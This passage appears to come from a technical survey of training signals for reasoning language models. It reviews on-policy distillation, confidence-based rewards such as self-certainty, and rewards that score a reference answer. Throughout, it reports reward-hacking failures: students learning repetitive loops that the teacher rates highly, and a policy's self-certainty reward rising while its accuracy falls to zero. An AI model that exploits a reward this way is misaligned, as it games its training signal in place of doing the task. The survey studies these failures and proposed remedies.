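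Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 blog post *On-Policy Distillation* describes the usual procedure. The student generates a response to a prompt. The teacher processes that response in a single pass and returns the log-probability of each token given the prompt and the student's preceding tokens. Each token's weight in the update, called its advantage, is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −3.0. The student then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

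On-policy distillation is popular because it gives feedback on every token and needs no answer key. According to figures the post cites from Qwen3's developers, their model scored 67.6% on a mathematics contest after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it.

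Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low KL divergence implies "a high probability of desirable behavior from the teacher model's point of view". An example in the same post weakens this claim. A student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher, which answers the question correctly, gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning. But it did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. Each token's score depends on how well it follows from the preceding text, even if that text is nonsense.

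### A success and a collapse

Cui and colleagues compared a run that worked with one that collapsed. In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own starting model. In the collapsed run, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model without instruction training. These are the results on 90 problems from AIME, an American high-school contest:

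| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Hit length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

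The Qwen3-4B teacher never repeated itself severely, but its student did so in 38% of responses and almost always reached the length limit. Neither accuracy nor training loss would have revealed the problem, because accuracy rose slightly and the loss converged as smoothly as in the successful run.

In the successful run, distillation mostly made the student more likely to write solutions it could already find. The researchers found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. The original student solved 73 of the 90 problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each, and the distilled student solved 65 with 256. Only the original student got the extra attempts, so this difference does not show that distillation left the student unable to solve problems it could solve before.

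If distillation mainly amplifies what the student already writes, it can amplify bad responses too. Cui and colleagues ranked responses from each untrained student by their average advantage. With JustRL, higher-ranked responses were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B, the highest-ranked responses were almost never correct, and they were longer and more repetitive than the rest. One response in the top tenth, to a question about walking speed, repeated "T 10" 2,043 times.

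A loop can get the top score even if the teacher does not favour loops over good solutions. At any prefix, the average advantage over the student's possible next tokens is minus the reverse KL to the teacher, so it is at most zero. A weak student's attempt at mathematics might average −0.3 per token because the two models often assign different probabilities. A loop might average −0.001, and so rank higher, because both models can predict the next repetition and assign it nearly the same probability.

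### The teacher inside a loop

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, examined individual tokens while distilling OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their examples, the student kept reasoning after reaching an answer, repeated "wait", and eventually wrote malformed text in another language. The teacher still gave many of these tokens high probability. Fu and colleagues suggest that some of this may reflect the teacher's own habits. This is plausible, since the smaller OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses in the tests described earlier. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

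Yu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the share of the student's rollouts containing loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it. They then varied the number of repetitions in the prefix, using loops the student had written. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, and the teacher's entropy fell too. In one rollout where the student repeated the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", the two models' most probable tokens matched at every position, and the median divergence was only 0.0004 nats.

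Next, they tested whether the teacher would leave a loop if it took over the writing. They cut each looping response 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. They counted the teacher as continuing the loop if at least 80% of the eight-token sequences it wrote had already appeared in the last part of the student's text, which happened in 93% of cases. The teacher always chose its most probable token in this test, which makes loops more likely than ordinary sampling does, so 93% probably overestimates how often it would stay in a loop under normal use. The result does show that the teacher's most probable next token usually continues the loop, and on-policy distillation rewards the student for agreeing with that prediction.

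### Wrong prefixes and weak signals

A student can also go wrong without repeating itself. In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call a partial solution a prefix failure if it cannot lead to the right answer without a correction. After such a prefix, the teacher tends to divide its probability between continuing the mistake and starting a correction with a word such as "Wait".

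Even an ideal teacher has trouble teaching the correction, because the student's response is already complete. Suppose the student makes an algebra error and continues for 50 tokens. The teacher can assign a high probability to "Wait" at each of those positions, but each successive prefix contains more of the wrong solution. The student may learn to write "Wait" but gets no example of what should follow it.

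Reverse KL further weakens the training signal because it weights each token by the student's own probability. Yu and colleagues found that at 1.3% of positions outside loops, the teacher's first choice was not among the student's 16 most probable tokens. The student's median probability for such a token was about 0.0002. At that probability, the token would appear on average once in nearly 5,000 samples from the same prefix, while their training runs drew four responses per prompt.

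In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well a teacher can recover from a student's mistakes. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but also sees a reference solution. They cut the student's responses at various lengths and had the teacher finish them. When the student's full response had ended in a wrong answer, the teacher's accuracy fell as it was given more of the response, whereas for correct responses it stayed stable or improved.

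In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B only on problems that it often failed. Training brought the student closer to the teacher but lowered its accuracy on new problems. They report declines in all eight configurations they count. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight would move in the same direction with a probability of 0.0078. Only six of the eight used distillation, since one had no teacher and another imitated reference solutions, and for those six the probability is about 0.03. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, because the main test had only 30 problems and three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 percentage points.

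The same software raised a weaker student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 easier problems, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues also tried using the teacher's likelihood to choose between rewritten prompts, but it correlated at −0.41 with correct answers. The teacher's likelihood was therefore a poor guide to correctness on hard problems, even without loops.

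In other runs, training stalls. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of models on code and mathematics. With two teachers made by training the student further with reinforcement learning, the loss fell by an average of 96.2% over 200 updates. With five larger teachers, it fell by only 25.1%, and the students closed less than half of the accuracy gap. In the stalled runs that they examined more closely, a measure of the gradient's strength dropped roughly tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. The signal therefore weakened while the two models still disagreed, unlike in a loop, where it disappears because they agree. The measure is noisy, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim to know why the gradient weakened.

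### Why the exact objective does not prevent collapse

The collapse is puzzling, since training aims at a copy of the teacher, which rarely loops.

One reason is that a small student may be unable to copy the teacher closely. Suppose its average divergence on ordinary solutions is at best 0.05 nats per token, or 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that the teacher would start a certain loop with a probability of 1 in 3 million and then almost always continue it. A student that always writes this loop has a divergence of about 15 nats, nearly all of it from starting the loop. Under the exact objective, the looping student is therefore closer to the teacher than the student that tries to solve problems.

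Averaging over tokens favors the loop even more. If the loop runs for 8,000 tokens, its average divergence is 0.002 nats per token, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary solutions. The claim that the reward is unhackable is therefore reasonable when the student's total divergence over whole responses is close to zero, but it fails when only the per-token divergence is low.

In practice, the usual updates do not follow the exact objective either. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* splits the gradient of the loss into two parts:

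∇L = g + h

Here g improves the match at the prefixes the student currently visits, and h accounts for how updating the student changes those prefixes. Standard training holds the prefixes fixed during each update and follows only g. If h opposes g strongly enough, following g no longer reduces the loss.

Fu and colleagues describe a similar omission in terms of tokens. The exact gradient weights each token by its own advantage plus the advantages of all later tokens, while the standard estimate keeps only the token's own. They accept this error because, in the worst case, the variance of the exact estimate grows with the fourth power of response length, while that of the standard estimate grows with the square. In a small simulated control task, students trained with the exact version often drifted away from their targets. Thinking Machines Lab also found no benefit from counting later tokens.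 In *OPD+*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that a common shortcut, treating part of the loss as a constant during the update, gives biased gradients for general measures of divergence.

When training ignores later tokens, it no longer rewards the student for entering a loop where agreement is easy, so the 15-nat example does not describe what these updates directly encourage. But it also does not penalise a plausible token for the bad text that follows it.

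Loops could still spread if the student learns to continue them like the teacher before it learns to avoid starting them. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of starting a loop in every 100 tokens and a 20% chance of stopping after each repetition. Its loops last five repetitions on average, and most responses recover. If the teacher's chance of stopping is only 0.1%, a student that copies it will write loops that average 1,000 repetitions. About 11% of its 1,200-token responses would then run to the length limit, even though it starts loops no more often than before. Further training could remove the loops by teaching the student to start them as rarely as the teacher does. But copying a repeated phrase is probably easier to learn than solving contest problems, so a short training run may teach the student to continue loops without teaching it to avoid starting them.

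This explanation is possible, but the experiments have not tested it, and it cannot account for the whole collapse. In Cui and colleagues' collapsed run, 99.4% of responses reached the length limit, but most of them did not repeat severely, so the student must also have become less likely to finish its responses for other reasons.

Cui and colleagues argue instead that when most advantages are negative, training mainly lowers probabilities, and it lowers those of tokens in loops the least. This fits the ranking of responses before training. But if training sampled every possible next token at a prefix many times, a negative average advantage there would have no effect, because lowering one token's probability raises the others'. The explanation therefore also requires another factor, such as having only one sample at most prefixes or limits on the size of updates.

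The way they averaged the loss may also have weakened the penalty for starting a loop. They averaged over the tokens in each response first and then over responses, so the tokens that began an 8,160-token loop had only about a seventh of the weight they would have had in a 1,180-token response.

Longer training might not solve the problem. Cui and colleagues trained for only 100 rounds of 256 responses, but in the stalled runs, the losses for the larger teachers had stopped falling well before the end.

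### Has the teacher misjudged the loop?

A teacher might give a loop high probability either because it misjudges text unlike anything it would write (estimation error) or because it correctly predicts that the loop will continue (target mismatch).

Most of the evidence about loops favours target mismatch. The teacher's confidence rises with each repetition, as an accurate predictor's should. Cui and colleagues found a similar collapse when they replaced the 4-billion-parameter teacher with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. If a weak teacher's errors caused the collapse, we would expect better teachers to reduce it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three models come from the same family and may share some errors.

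Estimation error is a more plausible explanation for the malformed text in Fu and colleagues' examples, because that text has no obvious pattern to continue. They also found that the gap between the two models' log-probabilities varied more widely later in responses, where prefixes had drifted further from what the teacher would write. But either model's errors could produce a wide gap.

Wrong solutions are harder to classify. The fall in accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured shows that teachers have trouble rescuing bad solutions. It doesn't show that the teachers' probabilities are inaccurate, because even a perfect predictor of what people write would predict that many mistaken solutions lead to a mistaken answer.

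Missing coverage does not cause the collapse, just as it does not with other frozen scoring models. The student's rollouts leave out many tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, but the teacher's full distribution can fill this gap.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy, which Cui and colleagues call masking, is to leave responses that hit the length limit out of the update. Only about 10% of responses still contributed to training, but the student recovered from its early degeneration. Average accuracy over four sets of problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2% with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, from 10.4% to 10.9% with the 8-billion-parameter one, and from 10.5% to 13.1% with the largest. Masking cannot catch a loop that ends before the limit. For example, one of the untrained student's highest-ranked responses repeated a meaningless string 2,155 times and stopped after 6,465 tokens.

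Starting from a fine-tuned student avoided the collapse from the beginning and gave the best accuracy, 16.4%. This student was also better at mathematics before distillation, so not all of the gain came from avoiding loops. Thinking Machines Lab also started with a fine-tuned student, trained on 400,000 prompts, and the student's accuracy on AIME then rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* tried fine-tuning first in two of its stalled runs, and it did not help. Final accuracy was 40.2% with fine-tuning and 42.7% without it in one run, and 22.6% and 22.7% in the other. Those runs had a different problem, so their results do not contradict the earlier ones.

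Top-K matching compares the teacher and student on several candidate tokens instead of only the sampled one. Fu and colleagues take the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each prefix, rescale both models' probabilities to sum to one over those tokens, and minimise the reverse KL between them. On five sets of mathematics problems, this raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 41.7%. But much of the gain may come from avoiding a tokenisation problem. Two models can split the same text into different tokens, so the teacher may give a low score to a token that begins a word it would also have produced. Ignoring the special tokens most affected by this raised the standard single-token method's accuracy to 40.7%.

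Top-K matching also depended on how the student sampled its responses. Fu and colleagues tried top-p sampling, limiting each choice to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. On one year's AIME problems, this raised the standard method's score from 20.4% to 21.6% and top-K matching's from 17.7% to 23.6%. Keeping the student away from strange prefixes therefore seems to be part of the remedy.

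Rescaling can hide a large difference between the teacher and the student. Suppose the teacher gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, while the student gives them 0.003 and 0.001. After rescaling over these two tokens, both models have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the loss is zero even though the student almost always writes something else. Without rescaling, however, Fu and colleagues' training collapsed quickly. Top-K matching also doesn't discourage a loop once it has started, because the teacher's most likely token is then usually the one that continues it.

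Yu and colleagues instead propose TIDE, which combines two corrections and applies each only where the models disagree most. The first limits the penalty on a token to which the teacher gives very low probability. It replaces a negative advantage A with 2(exp(A/2) − 1), which is never below −2. An advantage of −0.1 hardly changes, while one of −10 becomes −1.99. The second trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, without rescaling the student's probabilities, so the student can learn tokens that it would almost never sample.

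For the pair that had developed loops, TIDE raised accuracy from 6.9% to 20.3% and cut the average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. For a better-matched pair, accuracy rose only from 45.7% to 46.7%. Accuracy was again a poor measure of degeneration, because reducing the weight on the second correction to a quarter left accuracy at 20.1% but raised the average response to 26,900 tokens.

These methods change how training scores a response but leave its prefixes as they are. Jiang and colleagues instead have the teacher rewrite the student's response before distilling on the rewritten version. The student can then train on a whole correction, including the steps after "Wait". This gave the best average results on mathematics among the methods they compared, but mixed results on code.

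If a program can check the final answer, developers can also use the result to decide when to trust the teacher, which is known as reward gating. They might count the teacher's feedback in full for correct responses and limit or ignore it for incorrect ones. In self-distillation, Wang and colleagues use all of each correct response but only the beginning of each incorrect one, up to about the point where the teacher's average entropy on incorrect responses begins to exceed that on correct ones. This improved on ordinary self-distillation at all three sizes of Qwen3 they tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. However, gating needs checkable answers, and part of the appeal of distillation was that it didn't need them.

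Nearly all of this evidence comes from students with at most 8 billion parameters, many of them Qwen models, working on mathematics. Stronger students may start fewer loops, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did in the low-temperature tests described earlier. But the collapse with a 30-billion-parameter teacher suggests that a larger teacher alone is not enough to prevent the problem. The experiments also provide little evidence about conversation or open-ended writing, where a bad response may be neither repetitive nor long enough to reach a length limit.

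## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence?

On-policy distillation needs a second model to score the student's text. Alternatively, the policy can score itself and be rewarded for the responses it is most confident in. This requires no teacher, answer key or human judges, but it assumes that a model tends to be more confident when it is right.

### Three measures of confidence

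For a response y of n tokens, the three most common rewards are:

self-certainty = (1/n) Σₜ KL(U‖π(·∣hₜ))

negative entropy = −(1/n) Σₜ H(π(·∣hₜ))

average log-likelihood = (1/n) Σₜ log π(yₜ∣hₜ)

U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the self-certainty at one position is −(1/V) Σⱼ log[V π(j∣hₜ)]. Researchers often call the third reward "trajectory-level entropy".

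Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The table shows each reward at a single position as the policy's probability of A rises.

| Probability of A | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Log-likelihood if A is sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | −0.325 | −0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | −0.056 | −0.010 |
| 0.999 | 2.76 | −0.008 | −0.001 |

Log-likelihood, negative entropy and self-certainty all rise as the distribution sharpens. The log-likelihood also depends on which token the policy samples, and would fall to −6.9 in the last row if the policy sampled B. Its average over samples equals the negative entropy. Neither of these two can exceed zero, while self-certainty has no upper limit.

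Self-certainty can also rise while the policy favors neither of its two most likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, self-certainty is 0.91. If the last probability falls to 0.0001 and the other two stay equal, self-certainty rises to 2.43, but entropy only falls from 0.74 to 0.69. The increase in self-certainty comes from the unlikely token becoming even less likely.

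*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on any of these rewards lowers the policy's entropy. The proofs for self-certainty and log-likelihood assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every choice.

### When the policy is its own scorer

A frozen model gives the same text the same score throughout training. When the policy scores its own outputs, each update also changes the reward, and the change can reinforce itself.

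Suppose a policy gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is a response's total log-likelihood under the current policy. In each round, training finds the best policy for the current rewards, with a KL penalty of weight 1 measured from the current policy. Each round then squares the odds of A against B, by the earlier formula for the optimal policy. The odds go from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1, 26 and 657, so A's probability reaches 0.998 after four rounds. If a frozen copy of the starting policy supplied the rewards, each round would only multiply the odds by 1.5, and A's probability would reach 0.88 after four rounds.

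Measuring the penalty from a fixed reference model does not solve the problem unless the penalty is very strong. The objective is then

E_π[log π(y∣x)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = (1 − β) E_π[log π(y∣x)] + β E_π[log π_ref(y∣x)]

If β is below 1, the first term reaches its maximum of zero when the policy always gives the same response, and the second is highest when that response is the reference model's most probable one. The best policy therefore always gives that response, which is often empty. Zhang and colleagues used a β of 0.005 in their experiments.

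### Gains without answers

Training on confidence can nevertheless work well at first. Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses GRPO but replaces the usual reward for a correct answer with self-certainty. They trained models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and tested them on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
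|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None (starting model) | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0% |
| | Correct answers | 74.7% | 56.0% | 5.6% |
| | Self-certainty | 71.1% | 53.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| | Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| | Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None (starting model) | 75.1% | 67.4% | 22.0% |
| | Correct answers | 91.7% | 75.8% | 29.6% |
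| | Self-certainty | 92.3% | 77.0% | 30.0% |

On mathematics, rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. It worked better on programming, which was not in the training data for either reward. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, also improved. Random rewards made Qwen2.5-3B much worse, so not just any reward would have produced the gains.

The largest gains probably involved little new mathematical ability. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored almost nothing at first because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the early gains from similar training to better instruction-following, with only a small improvement in reasoning. The runs were also short, at 58 updates for the two smaller models.

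Zhao and colleagues mention an analysis by Huang and others (2025) that describes this kind of self-improvement as sharpening. In this account, training concentrates probability on responses that the model already rates highly, so the model more reliably gives answers it previously gave only some of the time. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy is informative only if the starting model already assigns a useful amount of probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems in question.

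He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested this account by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with the model's own average log-likelihood as the reward. On 22 of the problems, training made the model more confident in its most probable answer without changing whether that answer was right. On the other three, the most probable answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

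Sharpening on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems that it mostly got wrong, and it learned to solve two others that it had not trained on. But these two had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were unusually likely to benefit.

### How accuracy can rise and then collapse

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, give a small example in which rewarding a policy's confidence first raises its accuracy and then lowers it. The policy chooses between the correct answer, C, and two wrong answers, B and W. At first it usually picks B, but it is more confident in what it writes after C, and more confident still after W. Training multiplies the probabilities of B, C and W by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), then rescales them to sum to 1. θ grows throughout training.

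| θ | B (wrong) | C (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

Accuracy rises while probability moves from B to C, then falls toward zero as probability moves from C to W. Expected self-certainty keeps rising even as accuracy falls. Confidence was useful for choosing between B and C, which made up nearly all of the original policy's answers, but not for choosing between C and the rare answer W.

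Real training runs have followed a similar course. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on each of the three rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, eventually below its starting level. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a step or a change of direction in reasoning, became less common. Models specialised in mathematics, however, kept improving. Instruction-tuned models gained little, which the researchers attribute to the models' low initial entropy.

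He et al. doubt that entropy determines the outcome. They used a different reward, majority voting, which gives a rollout credit for matching the most common answer in its group. Base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. Both findings can be true, since a base model can have more to gain at first and still collapse earlier.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming, comparing four confidence rewards with a reward for passing tests. Three of the confidence rewards were those described above, and the fourth was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They measured the model after about 100 updates.

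| | Near the start | Confidence rewards | Test-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response (tokens) | 7,300 | 731–1,049 | 5,300 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |
| Negative log-likelihood per token | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Measure of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |

Rewarding low entropy gave the best early result, 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, compared with 15.4% after 100 updates with the test-based reward. None of the confidence rewards sustained its gains. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by update 200.

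The clearest divergence between reward and accuracy comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between updates 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty, which served as the reward, rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that self-certainty showed no sign of reward hacking when the policy scored itself therefore does not hold for every model and training set-up.

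### Why some runs end in short answers and others in loops

The outcome depends partly on whether the reward is summed or averaged over tokens. He and colleagues found that rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, while rewarding average log-likelihood or low average entropy led to repetition. Zhao and colleagues saw the same contrast between total and average log-likelihood. When they rewarded low entropy, their 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt.

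A reward based on entropy summed over the tokens favours short responses for the same reason that total log-likelihood does. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tests such a reward as a way to shorten solutions.

This can't be the whole explanation, because all four confidence rewards in the programming study were averages, yet responses shrank by more than 85%. The policy can raise an average by adding tokens that are more predictable than the rest or by removing tokens that are less predictable. Which of these raises the average more depends on the responses the policy starts with.

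Suppose a reasoning model writes 6,300 tokens of exploratory reasoning, averaging −1.1 each, followed by 1,000 tokens of explanation and code, averaging −0.3. The overall average is −0.99. Filling an 8,192-token limit with repeated text at −0.05 per token raises it only to −0.89, while dropping the reasoning raises it to −0.3 if the rest stays as predictable. By contrast, a base model that starts with 300 tokens averaging −0.5 can raise its average to −0.07 by repeating itself up to a limit of 7,168 tokens.

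These length limits match the two studies, and the programming model's responses were already close to its limit, so the explanation is plausible. But neither study tested it by changing the limit or the starting length.

Self-certainty has no consistent effect on length, though Intuitor made responses longer in several of Zhao and colleagues' runs. Self-certainty degraded more slowly than the other token-based rewards in He and colleagues' experiments, and it didn't collapse during one pass through their data. This may be partly because it is sensitive to very unlikely tokens, so the policy can gain some reward without making its first choice more probable. But self-certainty did worst of the four rewards on programming, so it isn't reliably safer.

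### Normalising, filtering and stopping early

Intuitor trains with GRPO, which normalises rewards within each group of rollouts, so no response in a group of eight can have a weight above 2.5, however large its self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with optimising self-certainty directly, which raised accuracy at first and then made the model collapse. Direct optimisation can sharpen every next-token distribution in a response without improving the text, whereas Intuitor uses self-certainty only to decide which rollouts to reinforce.

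Normalising the rewards limits the size of each update but does not change which responses the update favours. Lu and colleagues' three-answer example uses normalised rewards and still collapses, and their real runs with Intuitor collapsed too.

The proposed remedy, SIF, compares responses across their range of token certainty. It sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty, then averages self-certainty within ten groups of 100 tokens, spaced from the most certain to the least. One response beats another if it scores higher in at least eight of the ten groups, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of its rivals for the same prompt. SIF excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens, which removes any direct incentive to write very short ones.

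The table shows average accuracy on 12 sets of mathematics and science problems. Intuitor's figure comes from the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, and SIF's comes from the end of training.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best | SIF, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% |

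Simpler changes did not work as well. Giving a fixed reward to the two most confident responses in each group raised peak accuracy on held-out mathematics to 75.9%, but accuracy had fallen to 6.1% by the end. Randomly discarding 40% of responses led to a final accuracy of 15.1%. SIF slowed the decline but did not stop it. Its accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway to 71.1% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. These runs lasted only 115 updates.

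Stopping early keeps the initial gains, but the reward keeps rising as accuracy falls, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop. They need some problems with known answers to detect the decline, though far fewer than they would need for training.

They can also switch to a verified reward. Jin and colleagues trained on self-certainty for different numbers of updates, then added 40 updates with the test-based reward. Switching after 50 updates gave 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as using the test-based reward from the start, but switching after 105 gave only 12.0%. The delay mattered less for two of the other rewards. With low entropy, for instance, switching after 50 and 105 updates gave 15.1% and 14.8%. Switching therefore reduces the number of test cases to write but doesn't improve final performance. In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues did find a small improvement. One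 pass with Intuitor followed by one rewarding correct answers gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes rewarding correct answers.

In the longest trial of label-free training covered here, He and colleagues combined the settings that had most delayed collapse, but the policy still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. In their 600-update runs, the policy collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems but not when trained on 128 or fewer. Both experiments used majority voting, which does not depend on token probabilities. Jin and colleagues used confidence rewards and found that training on only 279 programming problems delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

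### Unfamiliar text or the wrong target?

Estimation error does little to distort these rewards, because they measure the policy's confidence exactly. An image model can be wrong about how often house numbers occur among photographs, but a policy that gives a token a probability of 0.99 will write it in 99% of samples from that prefix. Missing coverage does not apply because these rewards don't use preference comparisons. The main cause of failure is target mismatch, since a policy can be confident in a wrong answer.

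Distribution shift still matters, because confidence may track correctness among the starting policy's responses but stop doing so as the policy changes. Jin and colleagues found that training a model on its own confidence made it more confident in both correct and incorrect programs. Its confidence then distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones less well than the confidence of a model trained on test results.

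Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing unfamiliar text when they used a frozen copy of the starting model to compute self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The frozen model had probably seen few answers like this, but its confidence in the easy added text may well have been justified. This failure therefore also looks more like target mismatch than estimation error.

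Errors in the starting model can still determine which wrong answers training amplifies. If these errors were the main cause of collapse, we would expect better models to train longer before collapsing. The results from He and colleagues are mixed. With majority voting, Qwen3 models lasted longer than the older Qwen2.5 models, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed before the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

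## Is it safer to score a known good answer?

Confidence rewards can favour wrong answers because they don't use the correct answer. When a dataset includes a good reference answer a for each prompt x, developers can instead reward the policy for reasoning z that makes that answer more probable.

Because the scored text is fixed, the policy can't replace it with a loop or an empty reply. But the reward doesn't require the reasoning to be sensible or even readable.

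### Four ways to score the answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the probability itself as the reward, in a method called VeriFree:

π(a∣x,z)

If only one string counts as correct, the probability the policy gives that string equals the average reward from an ordinary checker, which gives 1 when the policy writes the string and 0 otherwise. Strange reasoning cannot inflate this reward, because if the reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9, the policy will be right nine times out of ten. The two rewards differ when an answer has several correct forms. For example, if the dataset has 8/5, the policy gets no reward for making 1.6 more likely. Including equivalent answers in training slightly improved VeriFree's results.

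The logarithm matters for long answers because their raw probabilities are too small to be useful rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave the tokens of reference proofs an average log-probability of −1.29. At that average, a 300-token proof has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁸. Raising the average to −1.11 would be a clear improvement, but the probability would still be only about 1 in 10¹⁴⁵, so a reward equal to the probability would be effectively zero in both cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens.

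In the same example, the log-probability reward, log π(a∣x,z), rises from −387 to −333.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them:

(1/n) Σₜ π(aₜ∣x,z,a₁…aₜ₋₁)

Suppose the probability of the first token in a three-token answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05, while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The product, which is the sequence's likelihood, rises fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.032. The average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, so one unlikely synonym has little effect on it. RLPR uses the average and subtracts the average that the answer gets without reasoning. Using the sequence's likelihood instead of the average reduced accuracy on a set of science problems from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

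JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, scores a group of G attempts at reasoning together:

log[(1/G) Σᵢ π(a∣x,zᵢ)]

Each attempt's credit is the group's score minus the score without that attempt. If one attempt gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.01 each, the group's score is −1.46. Without the first attempt the score would be −4.61, so that attempt gets a credit of 3.15, while each of the others gets −0.28.

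### Better reasoning or a memorised answer?

When the policy scores its own reasoning, training can raise the reward in two ways. It can make helpful reasoning more likely, or it can make the reference answer more likely after whatever reasoning the policy wrote. For a reward R, the update follows

E_z[R ∇log π(z∣x) + ∇R]

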